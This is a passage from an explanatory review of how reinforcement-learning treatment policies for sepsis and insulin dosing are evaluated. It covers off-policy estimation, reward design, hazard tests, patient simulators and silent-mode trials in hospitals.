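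**Coarse time steps.** The AI Clinician's data was divided into four-hour steps, but a vasopressor works almost at once. Suppose a patient's hourly blood pressure readings are 75, 50, 72 and 75, and a doctor started norepinephrine at the second reading. For that step, the data kept the average pressure, 68, and the highest vasopressor dose. The record then shows a patient with acceptable pressure on a vasopressor, but not whether the drug came before or after the fall. Jeter and colleagues argue that a policy could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

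Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour steps are "quite coarse" and call them a compromise between the available data and the speed of change. Shorter steps would mean more decisions per patient, and so fewer records that match the policy throughout. A 72-hour course contains 18 four-hour decisions or 72 hourly ones. If doctors matched the policy 90 per cent of the time at each decision, 15 per cent of records would match throughout with four-hour steps and 0.05 per cent with hourly steps. Agreement would probably be higher for hourly decisions, since many doses stay the same from one hour to the next, but the loss of matching records could still be large.

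The AI Clinician was rewarded only at the end, for the patient's survival, with no reward for restoring blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues say this prevented it from learning what the drugs do to blood pressure. They describe a patient whose pressure stayed below 65 for much of a 15-hour period while their re-created policy recommended no treatment. Gottesman and colleagues had raised the related statistical problem that when up to 20 decisions precede one outcome, analysts can rarely tell which decision helped.

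The team has a stronger reply to this criticism. In earlier trials, treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels sometimes led to worse survival, and doctors often give too much fluid to improve such numbers. The team chose survival because it matters to patients. They also point out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances that the data did not capture. One patient's case from a different model is weak evidence about the AI Clinician, but it is still difficult to learn from a single late outcome.

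An algorithm can overrate a treatment that few patients received, because a few chance survivals can make it look effective. The team had tried to prevent this by leaving out rare transitions. In their reply, they report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, almost a third, doctors had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less.

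Even 5 per cent is a low probability for importance sampling. To keep more records in the analysis, the team evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1 per cent. If a patient received the recommended action and doctors chose it 5 per cent of the time, the ratio for that decision is 0.99/0.05, or about 20. Two such decisions in a row give a weight of about 390. If the patient received a different action that doctors chose 30 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 0.0014, assuming the 1 per cent is spread evenly. Softening gives every patient some weight, but most of the weight still falls on the few whose treatment matched the recommendations.

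Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the table of transition probabilities fitted the data. The team simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' own policy and got a death rate of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the records. This shows that the table reproduces the average outcome of doctors' usual treatment. Rare actions hardly affect that average, so the check would not detect errors in the probabilities for those actions.

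In the original paper's comparison, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues thought this indicated a problem with the model or the evaluation. The developers replied that the no-drug policy's score was based only on the healthiest patients, those who never received a drug. They added that the AI Clinician's score cannot have the same bias, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

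Their explanation of the no-drug score is correct, but the estimator still ranked a plainly dangerous policy above ordinary care. The high vasopressor doses show that the AI Clinician had not learned to do nothing, but they don't show that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were typical. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiments with a similar policy, such patients were not typical.

Those experiments also compared the learned policy with doctors' decisions, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy had a modest lead under a weighted doubly robust estimator, though the four medians were close. The possible lead disappeared under a weighted importance sampling estimator, which uses no model of the patients.

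Some of the critics and developers agreed on much. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, concluded that learning from past records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, and less so for discovering new treatments.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a study known as OVISS, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. Septic shock is sepsis with persistently low blood pressure that fluids alone do not correct. Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor, and doctors can add vasopressin, a hormone that tightens blood vessels through a different mechanism. According to the review *Optimizing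 Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, patients in septic shock have less vasopressin than their low blood pressure would call for.

The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, kept 628 from the same hospitals for an internal check, and used 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals for external tests. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin or wait, but not what dose to give.

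The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, which reviews the study for intensive care doctors, lists the rewards. SOFA scores total failure across six organ systems from 0 to 24, and lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure rises from below 65 to 65 or more within four hours | +1 |
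| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Death | −20 |

In the external data, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. It would also have started the drug earlier and in milder illness.

| At the start of vasopressin (medians) | Doctors | Learned rule |
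|---|---|---|
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule scored an estimated 31 reward points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). In the small internal test set, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). Points on the scale above do not convert directly into lives saved.

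The researchers compared hours in which the doctor's action matched the rule with hours in which it didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between the patients. Hours in which the rule recommended waiting and the doctor waited counted as matches. Matches were associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91).

CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reported the OVISS result as a 19 per cent reduction in the odds of death "compared with usual care". But all the patients received usual care, and the study compared some of that care with the rest. In the same article, Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

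### Which criticisms OVISS answers

The hourly steps capture much more of how vasopressors work than four-hour steps do. The policy also gets feedback during the stay and chooses between two actions instead of 25. Its external data came from three separate sources, and it clearly did not learn to intervene only rarely. The researchers also checked for hidden confounding. In one check, they looked for an association between matching the rule and whether a death fell in an odd or even time block, which matching could not affect, and found none.

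Rarely taken actions are still a problem, because the rule nearly triples the use of vasopressin and so differs greatly from what doctors did. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 received it in the hour the rule recommended, so few records match the rule's main recommendation exactly. The Bottom Line adds that the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, can select actions nobody took in a given state and was not penalized for doing so.

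Unmeasured confounding also remains because the data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. The E-value was only 1.46, so a fairly weak unmeasured confounder could explain the result.

Confounding could bias the results in either direction. Doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, which would make the drug look harmful and count against a rule that favours more of it. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, another study of past records, 53.8 per cent of patients given vasopressin died, against 38.1 per cent of those on norepinephrine alone. But Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could improve survival by itself and make the rule look better than it is.

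The result also depends on how the researchers set up the analysis. When they repeated it with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. Reducing the weight on later rewards from 0.99 to 0.95 per step moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Each change produces a new rule, so these results do not disprove the original result, but they make it hard to attribute the benefit to vasopressin timing alone. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that another sepsis algorithm's policy also changed significantly with the time step, the reward, the input variables and even the random seed.

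The reward points don't always reflect whether a patient does well. According to The Bottom Line's calculation, which counts only survival points and the death penalty, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. Vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so starting it tends to earn the norepinephrine point whether or not the patient is better off. The standard SOFA score counts norepinephrine too, so the substitution may also earn some of the points tied to that score.

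Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, warn that small rewards of this kind can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. They recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty for death too large for the other rewards to exceed. The equal-weights test instead made death count for less.

Murray and colleagues also think the study compared the learned rule with alternatives that were too weak. These were three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 or norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three did worse than the doctors' actual decisions. Murray and colleagues suggest thresholds closer to current guidance, such as a lactate above 2 or norepinephrine above 0.25. The learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, so a simple instruction to start early might achieve much of its apparent benefit. Randomised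 trials of vasopressin and related drugs have so far shown at most a small effect on mortality, which is another reason for caution.

### Choosing what to reward

Researchers still do not agree on how to define the reward for sepsis treatment. *medR* (2026), which automates reward design, lists three standard approaches: scoring only survival or death, scoring changes in the patient's condition during treatment, and combining the two.

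A combined reward requires someone to decide how much each change counts. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) adds 15 points for survival and subtracts 15 for death. It also subtracts 0.125 points for each one-point rise in SOFA and 2 × tanh(rise) for a rise in lactate. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a single lactate result can't outweigh death. But if lactate is in its usual units, a rise of 1 mmol/L subtracts about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half of that score's range. A breach of sepsis guidelines subtracts 10 points, two-thirds of the penalty for death. The SOFA and lactate terms come from an earlier sepsis policy, so such choices can pass from one study to the next.

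*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also scores organ failure, but deducts points for using vasopressors and sets a safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate. The deduction discourages vasopressors, which the AI Clinician, with no such deduction, recommended more often. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that rewarding only a blood pressure target could have the opposite effect and lead to harmful overdosing of vasopressors.

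Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, avoid setting the points by hand. A language model reads each patient's discharge summary and rates the course of illness from 1, a rapid and possibly preventable death, to 5, a good recovery. A second model then learns a reward for each treatment step, so that patients with better ratings have higher totals. If patients i and j have total rewards Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the model gives this probability that i had the better course:

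P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 per cent. Training puts more weight on pairs with very different ratings and on summaries with more information about sepsis treatment.

Tan and colleagues trained every policy with the same algorithm, so that only the reward differed. Policies trained on their reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with mortality similar to that of policies trained on outcomes alone. Unlike a survival reward, the ratings distinguish a survivor who recovers well from one who leaves hospital with severe complications. However, a patient may fare well because the illness was mild, so a reward learned from summaries of how patients fared can still credit the treatment for a patient's good prognosis.

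### Copying harmful patterns

Even with a sensible reward, a policy can learn to treat patients wrongly from records that omit the reason for a decision. For example, doctors may stop vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care. If the records omit that reason, stopping the drug can look lethal. An algorithm that learns to reproduce doctors' decisions may instead learn to reduce the drug when patients are severely ill.

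Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove such cases from the AI Clinician's data. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. This rule removes many cases of treatment withdrawal, but not those in which doctors decided not to increase treatment.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* tests for the copied pattern directly by changing a patient's physiological measurements and checking whether the recommended treatment moves in the direction that sepsis guidelines support. One policy, the Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, even though rising lactate is a sign of worsening shock. A second policy, with added safeguards against confounding and rarely taken actions, responded in line with the guidelines. According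 to the paper, standard scores, including fitted Q-evaluation, cannot detect this fault.

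## Hazard tests and simulated patients

Off-policy evaluation gives an average over many patients, which can hide dangerous advice for a few of them. Testers can look for such advice directly, with hazard tests and simulations, before involving live patients. For a hazard test, experts describe situations where a particular treatment would be unsafe, and testers count how often the policy recommends it.

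### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a hazard test of the AI Clinician. The team included some of the AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London and safety engineers from the University of York. They used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that links each harm a system could cause to a safety requirement for the software.

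Specialists have no agreed definition of safe sepsis treatment, so the team used expert opinion and the literature to define two forms of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. They applied these definitions to 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, both in mmHg. CVP is measured in a large vein near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

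| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe action | Decision points at risk | Clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B. Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. Fluid withheld | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
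| D. Too much fluid | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians took one of these actions at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2 per cent of the total. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, which is 6.6 per cent fewer. Its rate was lower for all four hazards, but the difference for hazard C was not statistically significant. Hazard C had only 661 cases, too few for a gap of less than about 5 percentage points to reach significance. The significance test treats decisions as independent, although one patient can contribute many, so the p-values for the other hazards are probably too small.

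The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for every recorded decision that met one of the definitions. The new version recommended an unsafe action at 18,929 decision points, 12 per cent fewer than clinicians. That reduction is modest, given that the definitions are simple rules about measurements and doses and a programmer could block those actions outright, while a penalty only discourages them. If the new version also sorts patients into groups and picks one action per group, as the original did, a group may contain patients on both sides of a threshold, so the same action could be safe for some and unsafe for others.

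Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing the policy's value. They estimated that value at 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians. If survival still scored +100 and death −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients died, and a value of 0 would mean that about half of the clinicians' patients died. In the original study's records, fewer than a quarter did. Estimates this far from the records can't show that the policy became safer without losing value.

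### Flagged decisions and missing hazards

Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in more than half the hazard A cases, which suggests that many of these decisions weren't mistakes. These patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so their doctors may have tolerated a low reading because they were otherwise fairly well. Others were probably dying patients whom the exclusion rules missed. In hazard B, a doctor may keep the pressure high on purpose, for example when arteries in the brain have narrowed after a bleed. A policy with fewer flagged decisions than clinicians may therefore be safer, or it may be giving treatment to patients who don't need it.

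A policy can also avoid a hazard as defined without removing the danger. Hazard A applies only if the patient gets no vasopressor, so even a tiny dose avoids the penalty. The retrained AI Clinician recommended low vasopressor doses more often than before. Festor and colleagues suggest that the policy was correcting untreated low blood pressure, but the counts don't show whether the doses would have been large enough.

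The list covers only dangers that the experts thought of and could define from the recorded data. Festor and colleagues name several that they left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure. Habli and colleagues had already described another danger, that the AI Clinician could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose because it ignores the patient's earlier states. None of the four definitions compares a dose with the previous one, so a policy could swing between a high dose and none and still pass at every decision point, as long as the blood pressure stayed between 55 and 95.

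The test also uses only conditions that patients reached under clinicians' care, not those the policy's own doses might cause. It does not show whether a doctor would follow dangerous advice, which researchers have to study in experiments with clinicians.

### Asking experts to treat the same patients

Another approach needs no list of hazards. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, developed a successor to the AI Clinician that uses the patient's whole recorded history and chooses exact doses instead of broad bands. They then gave the records of ten MIMIC-III patients to three intensive care consultants, who entered the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give and how uncertain they were about each.

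The researchers used these answers to work out the range of doses each consultant would accept. They then checked whether that range included the dose in the record, the original AI Clinician's dose and the new policy's dose. In the table, "accepted" is the average share of consultants whose range included the dose.

| Source of the dose | Fluids: accepted | Fluids: outside all three ranges | Vasopressors: accepted | Vasopressors: outside all three ranges |
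|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 58% | 13% | 70% | 3% |
| Original AI Clinician | 62% | 10% | 47% | 23% |
| New policy | 64% | 3% | 64% | 3% |

These percentages fit a total of 30 decision points, so 23 per cent would be seven decisions and 3 per cent would be one. Even in a small pilot, the original AI Clinician's vasopressor advice stands out. But the fluid doses that doctors gave fell outside all three ranges more often than either policy's did. Li and colleagues note that in such cases the doctor may have been responding to something missing from the data. A dose that experts reject is therefore a reason to examine the case, but it doesn't prove an error. Li and colleagues also point out that a useful policy has to differ from clinicians enough to improve on them.

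They call their method "shadow mode", the other name for silent mode, but their consultants and policies worked from old records, not live data.

### How a virtual diabetes patient works

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator uses the same equations for every patient but varies body weight, insulin sensitivity (how strongly insulin lowers glucose) and other traits, so the same meal and insulin dose affect each patient differently.

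Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, set out the equations. Two of them track glucose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Gp is the amount in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and Gt is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle:

Change in Gp per minute = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

Change in Gt per minute = k₁Gp − k₂Gt − Uid

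EGP is the glucose the body produces, mainly in the liver, and Ra is the glucose arriving from a meal. Uii is the steady amount the brain and red blood cells use without insulin, E is the amount lost in urine, and Uid is the amount other tissues take up with insulin's help. The terms with k₁ and k₂ describe glucose moving between the two compartments. Suppose that in one minute the liver releases 1 mg/kg, the gut supplies 6, the brain and red blood cells use 1, and a net 3 moves into the slower tissues. Gp then rises by 3 mg/kg.

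Insulin reduces EGP and increases Uid:

Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx × X) × Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

X is the strength of insulin's action, which lags behind the insulin level in the blood. The other constants are specific to each patient. Because of the lag, a controller that gives a second dose too soon can cause low glucose later, as in the three-day insulin example.

A glucose reading alone can't show how much of a rise came from the meal and how much from the liver. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) describes the experiments that separated the two sources. Volunteers at the Mayo Clinic ate a meal containing a chemically labelled form of glucose while receiving two other labelled forms through a vein. Researchers could then track the three labels to measure glucose absorption, production and use separately.

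A simulated test repeats the same cycle:

1. The equations calculate the patient's glucose, including the effect of any meal that the tester has scheduled.
2. A sensor model turns this into a reading. It adds the lag between blood and the fluid under the skin, a calibration error, and random errors that carry over from one reading to the next.
3. The algorithm sees the reading, not the true glucose, and chooses a dose.
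4. A pump model delivers the insulin under the skin, from where it takes time to reach the blood.

Testers can also simulate emergencies too dangerous to try on a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated an insulin pump stuck at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. In a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in under 40 minutes. The same drop took more than two hours in a patient with very low sensitivity. These times indicate how quickly an alarm would have to work.

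### Acceptance in place of animal tests

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of closed-loop insulin control. That April it allowed a clinical trial to begin based only on simulated tests. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulation represents differences between people better than a small animal study, and tests an algorithm's limits more thoroughly in much less time. They had checked the simulator against human data, including glucose traces from a trial in children. In one demonstration, a common type of controller gave too much insulin after meals and caused low glucose a few hours later, a fault researchers had already seen in patients.

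The FDA accepted the simulator only as a substitute for animal testing. Algorithms still had to go through trials in people, and Kovatchev and colleagues thought it premature to say that the simulator had FDA approval. Later papers often call it approved anyway. One is *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which uses 20 virtual patients to test a controller based partly on reinforcement learning. The patients come from Simglucose, an open-source version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients, and the FDA's decision about the original doesn't automatically cover it.

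### What the simulator leaves out

The 2008 version underestimated low blood glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In real patients, insulin's effect on glucose uptake becomes stronger as glucose falls. The 2013 version therefore multiplies X by a factor that grows as glucose drops from the patient's normal level to 60 mg/dL. It also adds glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

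Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted both versions for single meals only. Testers could simulate a whole day, but the results would be unrealistic because a virtual patient's traits never changed, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) compared the simulator with 96 post-meal glucose traces from 24 patients and found that the 2013 version's virtual adults were representative. The thesis also found seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity among 20 patients. *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that reproduces changes over the day and the overnight rise in glucose.

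Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but the simulator doesn't model it, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Patients' habits matter too, and developers can add some of them. Cobelli describes tests of a glucose sensor that patients would use to choose their own doses. The researchers paired 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as different alert settings, to make 20,000 combinations. They ran another 20,000 for people who have trouble noticing low glucose.

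### Policies that exploit a simulator's errors

A learning algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most reward in the simulator, even if some of that reward exists only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a policy loses one point for every mg/dL above 70 and 100 points for any reading below 70, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL in the simulator. For a patient at 110 mg/dL, the best dose is 4 units, which brings glucose to exactly 70 and loses no points.

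Now suppose that in real patients, each unit lowers glucose by 15 mg/dL once glucose is below 90. The first 2 units bring the patient to 90 and the next 2 to 60, which incurs a 100-point penalty. A dose of 2 units would have incurred a 20-point penalty in both the simulator and the patient. The simulator is correct above 90, but optimizing for the reward led the policy to choose a dose that takes glucose below 90, where the simulator is wrong. Running more virtual patients with the same error would only make the 4-unit dose look more reliable.

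People can also tune an algorithm to a simulator's errors. A diabetes research consortium had a separate centre test its members' algorithms on the UVA/Padova simulator before the members applied to the FDA. Cobelli reports 140 submitted versions from about 16 projects, or roughly nine per project. Revising an algorithm after a failed test can remove real faults, but it also gives developers repeated chances to fit the algorithm to one set of virtual patients.

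Testing a policy on a simulator with different equations offers some protection. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* did this with 99 virtual patients from a simulator that includes exercise. The check was not fully independent, because the researchers first used the test scenario to fit their own model to those patients.

### Why sepsis has no comparable simulator

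Festor and colleagues relied on expert-defined hazards partly because sepsis has no high-performance simulator for exploring safety limits. An insulin policy mainly has to control blood glucose, which a sensor can measure every few minutes and which responds within hours. Sepsis affects many organs, and the outcome that matters most may come weeks after a dose. Researchers can feed labelled glucose to stable volunteers, but it is much harder to design an experiment that separates the effects of fluids, vasopressors, antibiotics and the infection itself in a critically ill patient.

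Even for diabetes, extending a simulator to new groups takes a lot of work. *Tailoring the Padova Type 2 Diabetes Simulator for Treatment Guidance* explains that a related simulator suits people with early type 2 diabetes, but not people with advanced disease or people from other age or ethnic groups. Studying each group with labelled glucose would be expensive and a heavy burden on patients.

The goal of treatment is also less clear in sepsis. A diabetes simulator can score a policy by how long glucose stays in an agreed range, but doctors have no equivalent range for sepsis and still disagree about blood pressure targets and fluids.

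Researchers therefore often train a patient model on hospital records. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) used this approach and found potentially better treatment strategies by blending the learned policy with clinicians' decisions. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict a patient's next measurements, then used it to search through possible courses of treatment. Such models inherit any confounding in the records and can overestimate the benefit of doses that clinicians rarely gave. Li and colleagues reduced the risk of overestimation by training their policy to stay close to clinicians' decisions, which also limits how far it can improve on them.

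## Silent mode: running on live data without acting

A trial in silent mode runs the system on live data but hides its output from staff, so it does not affect treatment. It exposes the system to problems that simulated patients do not present, such as a missing laboratory result or an image in the wrong file format. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several names for such a test, including silent trial, silent evaluation and shadow trial.

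### The steps of a silent trial

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the engineering in unusual detail. The software, also called DEPLOYR, connects researchers' models to the electronic record system at Stanford Health Care in California. A silent trial at Stanford or any other hospital has five steps.

1. *Connect to the live record.* Researchers usually train a model on a data warehouse, a processed copy of the records kept for research. DEPLOYR reads from the database that clinicians are using at that moment, so engineers have to match every input the model learned from with its live counterpart. They also choose what sets the model off. It can be an event, such as a doctor signing a laboratory order, or a timer that runs the model every 15 minutes for all patients on a ward.

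2. *Fix the model version.* If developers adjust the model halfway through, the final score describes neither version. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of software for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, therefore asks for a locked model at this stage. Developers may still repair a model that fails, but then they need new patients to test the repaired one.

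3. *Hide the output.* The system writes its output to a separate store that the treating staff can't see. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital did this for six months and 1,052 admissions. If clinicians saw the output, they might treat patients differently, and the outcomes would no longer be an independent check.

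4. *Log each output.* DEPLOYR saves every prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs the model received. The inputs let testers work out later whether a strange output came from the model or from a missing test result. For a treatment policy, the log also needs the dose the clinician chose.

5. *Compare the log with later events.* A scheduled program looks up what happened to each patient. If the model predicts readmission within 30 days, the program has to wait 30 days before it can score the prediction.

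The computing for silent mode is cheap. Corbin and colleagues spent less than $300 on cloud services for a five-week trial of 12 models, though the hospital also needed engineers, data scientists and specialists in its record system.

### Faults that appear only on live data

Silent trials of predictive models usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). A model that gives each patient a risk score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, but reduces *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under it equals the ranking chance described in the first section, with ties counted as half. An AUC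 of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

When a doctor ordered a blood test, the 12 Stanford models predicted whether the result would be abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUC on live patients than on past records. The drops ranged from 0.01 for calcium, which is within sampling error, to 0.08 for sodium (from 0.79 to 0.71). Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes: patients or practice had changed, the engineers had matched old and live data imperfectly, and some data in the warehouse had not been available when the test was ordered. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy a model on its silent-mode results rather than its results on past records.

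Silent mode can also reveal that researchers used information from the future to define their patient group. When researchers have complete records, they can easily exclude patients because of something that happened later. The AI Clinician's developers, for example, excluded patients who died soon after coming off vasopressors. This is sensible for training, but on a live ward those deaths haven't happened yet, so the software would have to make recommendations for those patients too, unless someone at the bedside identified them.

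Silent testing also prevents the model from altering its own results. Once clinicians act on a warning, they may prevent the event it predicted, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. Corbin and colleagues describe models that look like "victims of their own success" for this reason.

### The kidney model that flagged everyone

The clearest published example of a fault found in a silent trial comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage. In many infants the swelling resolves without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants would need an operation, so that the others could avoid repeated scans and invasive tests.

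The developers had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients' scans while the clinic, which did not see the predictions, treated them as usual. This first silent trial covered 523 scans from 150 patients. The team had set the alarm threshold to reach about 90 per cent sensitivity, because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful.

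| Model | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Patient's age and side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, image files converted | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| The same, retrained on both sets of data | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

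The original model flagged every scan when it ran on live patients. The confidence interval for its AUC was 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that it gave nearly every image the same score.

The team found three differences between the old patients and the new ones. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. A larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42 per cent compared with 36. Their images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustment.

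Giving the model each patient's age and kidney side hardly helped, and blanking out either one raised the AUC to no more than 0.57. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85, or to 0.84 for a version of the model that used only the images. Testing on the random fifth of the original data could not have revealed this fault, because those images were in the same format as the training images.

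The figure of 0.85 is slightly inflated because Kwong and colleagues had tried several repairs on the same patients. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 new patients. The AUC of 0.91 in that trial (0.92 with images alone) is better evidence that the repair worked.

Even the repaired model raised many false alarms. With a specificity of 54 per cent, and with obstruction in 75 of the 711 scans, only about one flagged scan in five would show an obstructed kidney. The check for unequal performance also relied on few cases for some groups. Sensitivity was 100 per cent for girls, but the second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. The team defined an obstruction by whether the patient eventually had an operation, so the AUC measures how well the model predicted surgeons' decisions, not whether those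 operations were necessary.

### How silent trials are run and reported

Few silent trials are as well documented as Toronto's. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published a scoping review of silent trials in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure. Some trials reported technical scores with little clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also describes the evidence from this stage as "conceptually unsettled". No formal guidelines exist, but McCradden, who co-wrote the review, leads a project called CANAIRI that is developing some. McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts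 an AI tool.

One reason for the variation is that silent trials serve different purposes. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used one mainly to choose settings. Their software detects 124 kinds of finding on a chest X-ray, and seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester had to decide which of these should move an X-ray up the queue. They ran the software silently for two months on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. A list of 41 findings would have prioritised 38 per cent of these X-rays and picked up 97 per cent of known cancers. The clinicians chose a list of 32, which would have prioritised 22 per cent of the X-rays and picked up 96 per cent of the cancers.

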